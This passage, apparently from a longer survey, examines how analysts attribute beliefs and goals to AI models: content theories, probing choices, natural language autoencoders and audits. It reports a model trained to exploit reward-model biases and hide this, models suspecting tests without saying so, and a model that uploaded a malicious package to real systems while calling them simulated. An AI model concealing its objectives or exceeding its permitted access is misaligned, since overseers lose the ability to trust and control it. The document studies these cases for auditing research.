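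Accuracy is their counterpart to charity. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, which is closer to Lewis's version, but rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test. A model trained on false information, such as a consistently false encyclopedia, might have coherent beliefs that guide everything it writes, but their inaccuracy would count against calling them beliefs.

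The criteria also don't cover desires, although the use criterion depends on them. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help both a model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, but the two will write different things. Researchers who don't know what a model wants can predict the effects of a change in its beliefs only in general terms.

### Several logs for the same system

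*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique log to recover. If attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, several incompatible sets of attitudes may meet every constraint equally well. The contents of the log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes.

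For example, the chess log could list the goal that the program's opponent loses instead of the goal that the program wins. In chess, one player wins exactly when the other loses, so both logs predict the same moves, and the same internal score for each position could measure progress toward either goal. The logs would predict different moves in a game that both players could win, but a program that only plays chess may have no dispositions about such games.

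The objection depends on there being two complete logs that meet every constraint, but the abstract doesn't give an example. Lewis's argument that errors can cancel out is a reason to expect such logs if attitudes only have to fit their causal roles, but it is a weaker reason once he adds limits on which beliefs and desires are reasonable. The objection also assumes interpretationism, and Chalmers does not rely on that view alone. He considers theories that assign content by information as well as use, which might distinguish logs that make sense of behavior equally well.

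### Why internal evidence may need behavior

Friedman and Duede raise a different problem with reading attitudes from activations. They discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. To accept a proposition is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. While preparing a case, for example, a defense lawyer may accept that the client is innocent without believing it.

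A state of acceptance could be accurate, coherent, present across many subjects and used by the model, so it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Friedman and Duede think existing probes are too coarse to distinguish it from belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by comparing contexts, because belief changes mainly with the evidence, while acceptance also changes with the practical stakes. To tell which a model has, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately.

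Friedman and Duede make a similar argument about desire. On one account they discuss, a system that desires something tends to act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, notice information relevant to it, and attend to reasons for having it. They suspect that observing a system's choices in different environments will be important for establishing that it has a desire, and that even perfect access to its internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient. They propose combining mechanistic tools with behavioral tests across many realistic contexts.

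The argument about acceptance is a convincing objection to testing a probe on one list of true and false sentences. It is a less convincing reason to put behavior first, because researchers can vary the stakes and record activations at the same time. If the model becomes more cautious as the stakes change but the direction stays fixed, that is evidence of a belief whose practical consequences have changed. A direction that moves with the stakes looks more like acceptance, even though the model's cautious behavior might be identical in both cases.

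New contexts can help. For example, we could offer the bidding program a bet that pays 10 coins if a red box contains a gem. It should pay up to 6 coins for the bet if it thinks the chance is 0.6, but only up to 3 if it thinks the chance is 0.3. If it pays 6, one could still insist that it thinks the chance is 0.3 and values coins won on red boxes twice as much as other coins. No bet of this kind can refute that interpretation. The desire it attributes is bizarre, which counts against it, but this is a constraint on interpretations rather than another observation.

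### Accepting a tie or trying to break it

One option is to accept some indeterminacy and keep only what the best interpretations have in common, as Lewis suggested. The chess log would then record that the program is trying to reach positions in which it wins and its opponent loses. Elliott explains that Lewis thought of contents as labels for states, like the numbers we use for temperatures, so some of the disagreement may also be notational. But if a system wants something on one interpretation and wants to avoid it on another, the part they share may leave out what an auditor or a helper needs to know.

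A second option is to add constraints. Lewis took his from the common-sense psychology people apply to one another. Elliott reports that Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. This assumption is sensible for Karl but harder to justify for a network, whose training differs from anyone's upbringing and might produce desires that would be bizarre in a person. Davidson also applied charity to desires, aiming to find the speaker "a lover of the good". This is a particular problem for safety, because an auditor who assumes that a model wants good things has assumed the answer to the audit's main question. Charity about beliefs is safer, because a model that does well at a task probably gets many facts about the task right, whatever it wants.

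A third option is to determine what a state represents from its causal role or function, without first asking which interpretation makes the system most reasonable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the main conditions these theories set for internal representation. Their states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and result from a selection process, namely training. On this approach, the color-dependent number in the bidding program represents the chance of a gem if it tracks how often gems turn up and training kept it for that reason.

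This supports attributing beliefs better than it supports attributing desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having both beliefs and desires. They also leave open the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our psychological concepts apply to such systems. A theory of function can also be ambiguous about goals. Training rewarded the chess program equally for winning and for making its opponent lose, so either could be its goal.

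## Whether internals alone can fix what a network's goals are about

If a state's content depends on its function, and training gave it that function, then its content depends partly on the network's history. Two networks with the same weights could therefore represent different things.

Suppose one company trains a small network to run a greenhouse heater, and another trains one to run a pump that fills a tank. The first network's input is the temperature in degrees, the second's is the water level in centimeters, and the target is 20 for both. If the training data contain the same numbers and both companies use the same starting weights and training procedure, the two networks will be identical. Each turns on its device when its input is below 20. In Chalmers's generalized sense, in which a thermostat can have a goal, one network has the goal of keeping a greenhouse warm and the other has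 the goal of keeping a tank full, but nothing inside either network shows which goal it has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Narrow Mental Content* calls content narrow if every exact duplicate of a system must share it, and wide, or "broad", if it also depends on the system's surroundings or history. The two controllers' goals differ in wide content.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

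The best-known argument for wide content comes from Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ is a different compound that looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, a man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same feelings and inner monologue. But Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O, while his double's referred to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but his double, who has never come across water, has no beliefs about it.

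Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not be exact duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earth's "aluminum" pans are made of molybdenum. Neural networks don't have this problem either, because anyone can copy the weights exactly.

In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge changed only the social surroundings. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and physical history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments outside the joints. There, the patient's belief is not about arthritis, and it may be true. Some philosophers dispute this conclusion. Gabriel Segal, for example, thinks that someone who believes arthritis can occur in the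 thigh has a private concept, which he wrongly associates with the word.

Moving a thinker does not immediately change what the thinker's thoughts are about. If Oscar traveled to Twin Earth, he would at first mistake XYZ for water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think his "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing. Similarly, if somebody connected the greenhouse controller to the tank, we might say at first that it was mistaking a water level for a temperature. After it had filled the tank for ten years, that would be strange to say, even though its weights had not changed.

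### What history, function and usage add

Philosophers disagree about which outside facts matter. According to causal theories, which go back to Saul Kripke's work on names, a word refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses that led to it. This suggests that the greenhouse copy's states are about temperature because temperatures produced the numbers in its training data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, other theories derive content from the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. Ruth Millikan's version emphasizes the user, or "consumer". *Teleosemantics* illustrates it with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means there is a leopard, because that is when running into a tree helps a monkey survive. Similarly, the greenhouse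 copy's "on" signal means the greenhouse is too cold, because that is when the heater should respond.

Shea also relies on function but gives internals a larger role. On his theory, internal states represent something when they have a useful relation to it, such as a correlation, and interact in an algorithm that helps the system perform a task. Natural selection and learning explain why such arrangements arise. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained controller's, the resulting controller would work just as well, but training would not have given it any function.

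A third group of theores adds a community's usage to the facts that determine what a word refers to. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, partly because he relied on people who could tell them apart. Community usage could matter a great deal for a model trained on human writing, though it matters little for a controller.

### The case against looking inside

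In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply ideas like these to AI. In their main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and every step of the calculation, but this doesn't help her understand. She understands more when she learns that the programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. With other training data, the same starting network could have become a program that guesses people's favorite movies.

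Cappelen and Dever compare the search for content inside a network to examining the atoms, molecules and threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They conclude that researchers can find out what an AI system's outputs mean only by looking at factors outside the system.

The duplicates show only that internals are not enough to fix wide content. Internals could still play a large part in fixing it. Cappelen and Dever allow for this when they first set out their view, but not in their conclusion. Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that if the right causal history were sufficient, a language model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would understand language. That is a good reason to require certain internals as well as the right history.

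A network's history helps explain what counts as a mistake. Cappelen and Dever describe a network trained to blink when it sees a stop sign. From its training, we know only that it responds to some property that most of the photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make such a network respond wrongly. But calling the response wrong assumes that the network's job is to detect stop signs. If its blinks mean only that the property is present, it has made no mistake.

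### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models seem to have an easier route to wide content, because the words they learn from already refer to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message. His only source on Peano is a short article that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Although his belief fits Gödel better, his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a speech community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

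A language model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence, and like Luke, it has never met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the central question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they leave it open. One objection is that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do, a requirement that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) attributes to Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention need only be implicit, as it is in young children, but they accept that it is unclear whether models can have even an implicit intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a separate concern that a causal link to human language may not be enough unless learning or selection has also given the model functions that involve the world.

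Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a model's words could refer to things even if the model had no intentions. If a page of a biography blows into a broken photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A language model can also write new sentences, and these can inherit meaning from the training text if the model is suitably sensitive to whether that text is intelligible. But models also invent names for new things, and these names can't inherit their reference from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald note that it would be easy to explain how such names refer if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, as they may on the interpretationist view.

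None of this settles what a model's *goals* are about. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the question of whether a model's words refer to things from the question of whether the model itself does. A photocopied letter that reads "I want Anna's approval" refers to Anna, even though the photocopier has no wants. The words may not even have their usual meaning. Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be using English words to express a category for which people have no word.

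### What duplicates share

Søgaard finds it absurd that one of two identical models could understand language while the other didn't, only because they were made differently. On that view, if someone copied a model and then copied the copies, some would understand language and others would not. He also imagines two companies that adjust copies of a model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and happen to end up with identical weights. He asks whether the same output from the two models would then mean different things.

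It is not absurd for two things to differ only in their history. A perfect counterfeit bill differs from a real one only in where it came from, and that difference matters to a court. But a vending machine treats the two bills alike, which suggests a better objection to relying on wide content. To explain what a system does, we should look at what it shares with its duplicates.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that internal duplicates must share some of the content of their beliefs and desires. He reasoned that beliefs and desires cause behavior because of their content, that causes act locally, and that duplicates have the same causal powers. Causal powers should be compared in the same surroundings, since an astronaut who can lift more on the Moon than we can on Earth is not therefore stronger. Burge replied that scientists often classify causes by their normal surroundings. For example, a heart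 and an organ that pumps waste are different kinds of organ even if a surgeon could swap them. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content, the kind fixed by internals alone.

Few would dispute that the causes of a neural network's behavior are local. Two copies with the same weights that receive the same input compute the same activations and the same output probabilities. Burge's reply may show that a good explanation should also include wide content, but it gives no reason to expect the copies to behave differently.

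The shared content is harder to specify. Fodor suggested treating it as a rule that takes a context and returns a wide content. The controllers' rule returns "keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees" in one context and "keep the water at 20 centimeters" in the other. The rule alone does not determine what would satisfy the goal, so some philosophers doubt that it counts as content. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne make a similar argument. In a variation on one of their examples, two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only one of them is right. Whether the shared thought is true depends on who is thinking it, so we have to specify the thinker as well. They argue that other cases require further additions that have no place in a useful notion of content.

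### Seeking the operator's approval

Suppose two copies of a language model each seek "the operator's approval". Anna operates the first copy and Ben operates the second. If Anna approves of some work and Ben does not, only the first copy's goal is satisfied. But the two copies will behave the same way as long as they receive the same text.

An auditor who treats a test on one copy of a model as evidence about another assumes that copies with matching activations behave alike. The operator in the test, Anna, may be a character the auditor made up, in which case the tested copy isn't seeking any real person's approval. Segal's argument for narrow content applies here. People who believed in witches reasoned and acted on their beliefs in the same way as if witches had been real. For the same reason, the auditor can learn from a test with a made-up operator, but only if the model's inputs in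 the test are sufficiently like those it will receive later. If the text reveals that Anna is fictional, the copies' activations no longer match.

Which part of the content the auditor needs depends on the question.

| Question | What the copies share | Who the operator is |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model hide a mistake to win approval? | Needed | Not needed |
| If someone else took over, would it start seeking that person's approval? | Needed | Not needed |
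| Whose approval is this copy seeking now? | Needed | Needed |
| Will this copy help to commit a fraud? | Needed | Needed |

For the second question, the auditor can test for an internal difference between a model that would follow any new operator and one that would keep working for Anna. This is possible even though the question concerns loyalty to a particular person and so may look like one about wide content. The last question needs both parts because eagerness to please may be harmless in Anna's copy but dangerous in Ben's, if Ben is a swindler.

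Wide content can also mislead an auditor. Suppose training rewarded a model whenever Anna approved of its work, and the model came to respond to the word "thanks" in her messages. On a theory based on training, we might say that the model seeks Anna's approval and sometimes fails to recognize it. That description may be true, but the auditor mainly needs to know that the model will try to get people to write "thanks".

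### What an auditor can record

The problem with duplicates is different from non-identifiability. Suppose researchers proved that the only algorithm that fits the controller is to subtract the input from 20 and switch on if the result is positive. They would have a unique explanation of its internals, but they still couldn't determine from any further experiment on the network whether it was controlling a temperature or a water level.

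However, the missing fact is easy to find in the company's records, which show that the numbers came from a thermometer. So even if internals do not fix what a goal is about, the goal may still be determinate.

Søgaard sorts the external factors into four kinds: training data, developers and annotators, the selection and evaluation of models, and the people a model interacts with. Developers can keep the data, the ratings and the instructions given to raters, and whoever deploys a model can log who operates it and which sensors or accounts it is connected to. Other facts are harder to recover. The training data may contain the name "Peano", but not the chain of speakers that connects the name to the man. Søgaard also notes that much of the training data has little influence on the final model, so a complete list of the data would not show which parts mattered.

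Even complete records would not settle which theory of content to use. Suppose Anna gave all the ratings during training, and Ben now operates a copy of the network. If content depends on causal history, the copy's goal may still be about Anna. If it depends on function, the goal could be Anna's approval or the approval of whoever gives the ratings, since training would have favored either. If it depends on the ordinary use of the word "operator", the goal is about Ben. Usage may not give a single answer either. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on many communities' writing might belong to all of them, which could leave the reference of some of its words indeterminate. They think the same is true of people, to a lesser extent.

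An auditor can report that Anna gave the ratings, that Ben operates the copy, and that in tests the model worked for whoever held the operator's account. Someone who knows these three facts can predict what the copy will do for Ben without settling the philosophical question of whose approval it wants.

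## How an analyst's choices affect the goals read from a model's internals

An analyst can look up who operates a model and who rated its training, but has to infer what the model is trying to do. Every step of that inference involves a choice. The table uses the example of an analyst who wants to know whether a language model seeks its operator's approval.

| Choice | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
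| What counts as a goal | A state that changes which outcome the model works toward | Not counted |
| Contrasting prompts | "Anna will read this" and "Nobody will read this" | 5 datasets |
| Layer | The 20th | 40 |
| Token position | The last word of the prompt | 3 |
| Method | A trained probe, or the difference between two averages | 2 |
| Threshold | A low or a high cutoff for calling a direction active | 2 |
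| Label | "Wants approval" or "expects to be checked" | Not counted |

These choices are interpreter degrees of freedom, because each can change what the analyst reads from the same network. The five rows with numbers allow 5 × 40 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,400 different analyses. If nothing in the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and the analyst uses a test with a 5% false positive rate, then on average 120 of these analyses will still pass. An analyst who runs them all and publishes only the best one will appear to have strong evidence for a goal the model doesn't have.

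The tests are not independent, because neighboring layers hold similar activations. The average number of passes is still 120, but the passes come in clusters, so the total varies more. If the tests were independent, the total would almost always be between 90 and 150. If all 40 layers always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 60 tests. About 5% of the time none would pass, and otherwise the passes would come in blocks of 40. A direction that passes at 40 layers in a row may therefore look well replicated when it passed by a single coincidence.

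Dividing 5% by 2,400 gives a significance threshold of about 0.00002, which is safe but stricter than necessary when tests overlap. A better correction is the kind Gröger and colleagues used to compare networks. Here the analyst would shuffle the labels on the prompts many times, rerun all 2,400 analyses each time, and require the real best score to beat the best score from 95% of the shuffles.

Such corrections only address chance. If the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, the result will pass however strict the test is, and the analyst must still decide what the difference means. The direction might represent approval, an audience, or the risk of being caught. Results also depend on the method. Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda in which the results of swapping activations varied with how the researchers corrupted the input and scored the output.

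### Parts without labels

Full access to a network does not settle which parts hold beliefs and which hold preferences. If every name in a robot's source code were replaced by a random string, an engineer could still see that modules K and Q both receive observations and both feed module Z, which moves the robot. But K could hold the robot's beliefs and Q its preferences, or the other way around, with the same connections.

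The engineer also decides where one module ends and the next begins, and could draw the boundaries so that K and Q only pass data along and Z does all the computation. The result is again one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate accounts, in which the planner ignores its reward function. If programmers had accurately named a variable "preferences", the engineer would know which part held the preferences, but training doesn't name variables.

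A robot may also have no single part that stores its preferences. Observers could instead be working them out from many variables, as economists work out an inflation rate from many prices.

As with the program that bid for sealed boxes, it helps to assume that observations change beliefs more than preferences. Under that assumption, if K changes with every observation and Q hardly changes, K is the better candidate for the beliefs. But the engineer brought that assumption to the code, and it can mislead. A stored map of the building would hardly change either, so the engineer could mistake it for a preference.

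### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, searched for goals in a network trained to reach cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network has several goals that depend on context. One could also describe it as having a single goal, in which distance determines how much the cheese and the corner each count.

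About halfway through the network, an activation consists of 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and picked out 11 whose high values follow the cheese. They then replaced the values in those 11 with values from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at a fork changed. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

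The second figure is a good control because it shows how much the replacement disturbs the network for reasons other than the cheese's position. The first figure may not be low, since two cheese positions may lie along the same branch of the maze.

Setting one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5 often drew the network toward the matching place in the maze. The researchers had tuned that value by hand on one maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than any of their edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

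Independent analysts would probably agree that these channels carry the position of the cheese, though they might not pick the same 11. They would be less likely to agree, from the channels alone, that the cheese is a goal, because a network trained to avoid cheese would also need to represent its position. The evidence that this network seeks cheese comes from its behavior, since it moves toward the edited location. Mini and colleagues also knew what to look for. The mazes contain one obvious target, and the researchers chose this network because earlier work had shown that it sometimes goes to the corner instead.

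### Asking a model to describe activations

A newer method seems to need less guidance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training favors texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

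1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method involves choices by the researchers, even though they don't specify which goal the verbalizer should find. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts", and that label is also a choice.

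Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose a text states that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. Replacing the second part with a false motive would change the score only if the new words led the reconstructor to produce a different activation. The score therefore doesn't test whether the text attributes the right goal to the model.

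An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this objection. They deleted single claims about the input from the texts and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But among false claims, deleting one on a related subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the truth. Both trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover claims about what the model was thinking.

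The analyst also chooses how long to train a natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that with more training, the texts became more useful for predicting behavior but included more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on auditing tasks and found that results on every task improved early in training but could get worse later on some.

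The analyst's choice of threshold also affects the result. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. If 0.1% of the texts did so by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. If 1% did, about 40% would be. The rule counted 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. The researchers accept that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

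The measure fell or stayed the same when researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic. It rose or fell as expected when they steered the model's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

Analysts can also suggest a motive by asking about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about an activation, and found that simply rewording the questions could shift the models' scores by 10% in either direction. One version of a question asked why the assistant had given its answer, while another asked whether it had answered "out of ethical concern".

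Researchers can test an NLA's text more strongly by editing it than by reading it. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after they added a random vector. They took this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would have been the same if the edit had changed a representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward a particular output, instead of a belief.

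### An objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective, so that auditors' findings could be checked against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included made-up documents about a paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favors recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

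An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. The researchers chose this agent because it did not know about the work by Marks and colleagues, and so did not already know the answer. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's texts described this as a known reward-model bias. Agents could succeed without access to the training data, and the NLA's training text contained none of the made-up documents.

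The website Noqta reports that agents with an NLA identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. If so, most attempts to find the planted motivation failed even with an NLA.

Knowing the answer also helped the researchers set up the audit. They trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. For their other main experiments, they used a layer two-thirds of the way through. When they tried that layer in this audit, the texts often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor who used it might have concluded that the model liked chocolate, not that it was trying to please a reward model.

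The researchers also had to choose how to grade the runs. An existing rubric gave too little credit to evidence from internals, so they added a clause and adjusted the rubric until it matched two authors' judgments of 22 reports. They then froze it and graded every run with it, which is good practice. But an agent succeeds under this rubric by showing that the model has learned that its biases are a documented phenomenon, and a model could have learned this even if its behavior still comes from 47 separate habits.

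The agents' expectations also affected the result. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with only the first stage, which contained the made-up documents. The agents with all the data expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mainly searched there.

### Motives in real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

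In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. It instead attributed their behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

The assessment used internal evidence but called it only weakly suggestive. One tool measures how much an activation resembles the activations that usually precede a given word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, this tool found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. NLA texts indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated.

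The researchers also looked for signs of rationalization in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They counted an answer if at least three of five NLA samples showed the signal on at least ten tokens, and 103 of 2,430 answers met this threshold. Anthropic offers the benign explanation that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so an NLA text about "building a justification for continuing" may describe only that argument.

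For another model, 10 of 210 answers met the same rule, but none of the answers in which the model chose to stop did. The strength of this comparison depends on how many such answers there were. If they met the rule at the same underlying rate as the 210, the chance that none would meet it is more than a third for 20 answers but less than 1% for 100.

The experiments on behavior were more informative. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions. When researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, though it went ahead about as often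 as before. But when they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

This could mean that the model had doubts it did not express, that it needed near certainty before it would stop, or that it tends to continue with whatever it has been doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when three more turns followed. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence showed.

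### What the remedies can fix

In preregistration, analysts fix their choices and state what would count as failure before seeing the results, as He and colleagues did for their claims about circuits. Running one planned analysis instead of 2,400 keeps the false-positive rate of a 5% test at 5%. Analysts should also register the rival readings and what each predicts. For example, a direction that represents approval should respond to private praise, while one that represents the risk of being caught should not. Preregistration reduces error, but it can't identify the correct reading if that reading is missing from the list.

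Several teams could study the same model without knowing what the others found or what the sponsor suspects, so that one team's guess doesn't shape another's. The evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently, but its investigators can read Anthropic's conclusions first. Even if blinded teams agree, they may share a bias from using the same tools. If they disagree, a team may have made a mistake, or the model's internals may not fix one reading. To find out which, each team could propose an experiment for which the two readings predict different results. If such an experiment exists, at least one team was missing evidence.

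Researchers can plant goals in models and measure how often a method finds them. If they also test unaltered models, they can measure how often the method reports a goal that nobody planted. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, and auditing agents succeeded most often with tools that only prompt the model.

Auditors' success also depends on how researchers plant the behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model verbalizes its planted bias and how often auditors find it without examining the model's internals. A goal that arises by accident may be harder to find. Šekrst and Geld note that models in ordinary use have no planted answer to check against.

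Planting a goal in a network cannot show that its internals fit more than one description of that goal, because the trainers' description supplies a label that the internals lack. The grader counts "exploits reward-model biases" as correct because the trainers intended the network to do that.

Baselines from untrained networks, like those Sutter and colleagues used for alignment maps, also catch errors, but they are less suitable for an NLA because it needs a model that can already write. A closer check for error would be to repeat the whole audit on the model as it was before researchers planted the objective, with analysts who don't know which version they have. If the analysts find a reward-seeker in both versions, the reading comes from the method or the analysts.

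Reporting every interpretation that passes is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with indeterminacy. It stops analysts from hiding the indeterminacy by choosing a favorite, though it doesn't remove it. For the approval study, analysts would report all 2,400 results and every label that fits the ones that pass. For each pair of labels, they would also describe an experiment that could separate the two, or state that no such experiment is known. If someone later proves that no experiment could separate two labels, better statistics and more teams won't help to choose between them.

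The list may still be incomplete, since it contains only the readings somebody thought of. It is useful anyway, because different readings suggest different precautions. If Mythos 5 overlooks ambiguous evidence, its operators should state plainly which systems are real. If it tends to continue what it has been doing, they should repeat the limits of the task as it works. Operators who don't know which reading is correct can do both.
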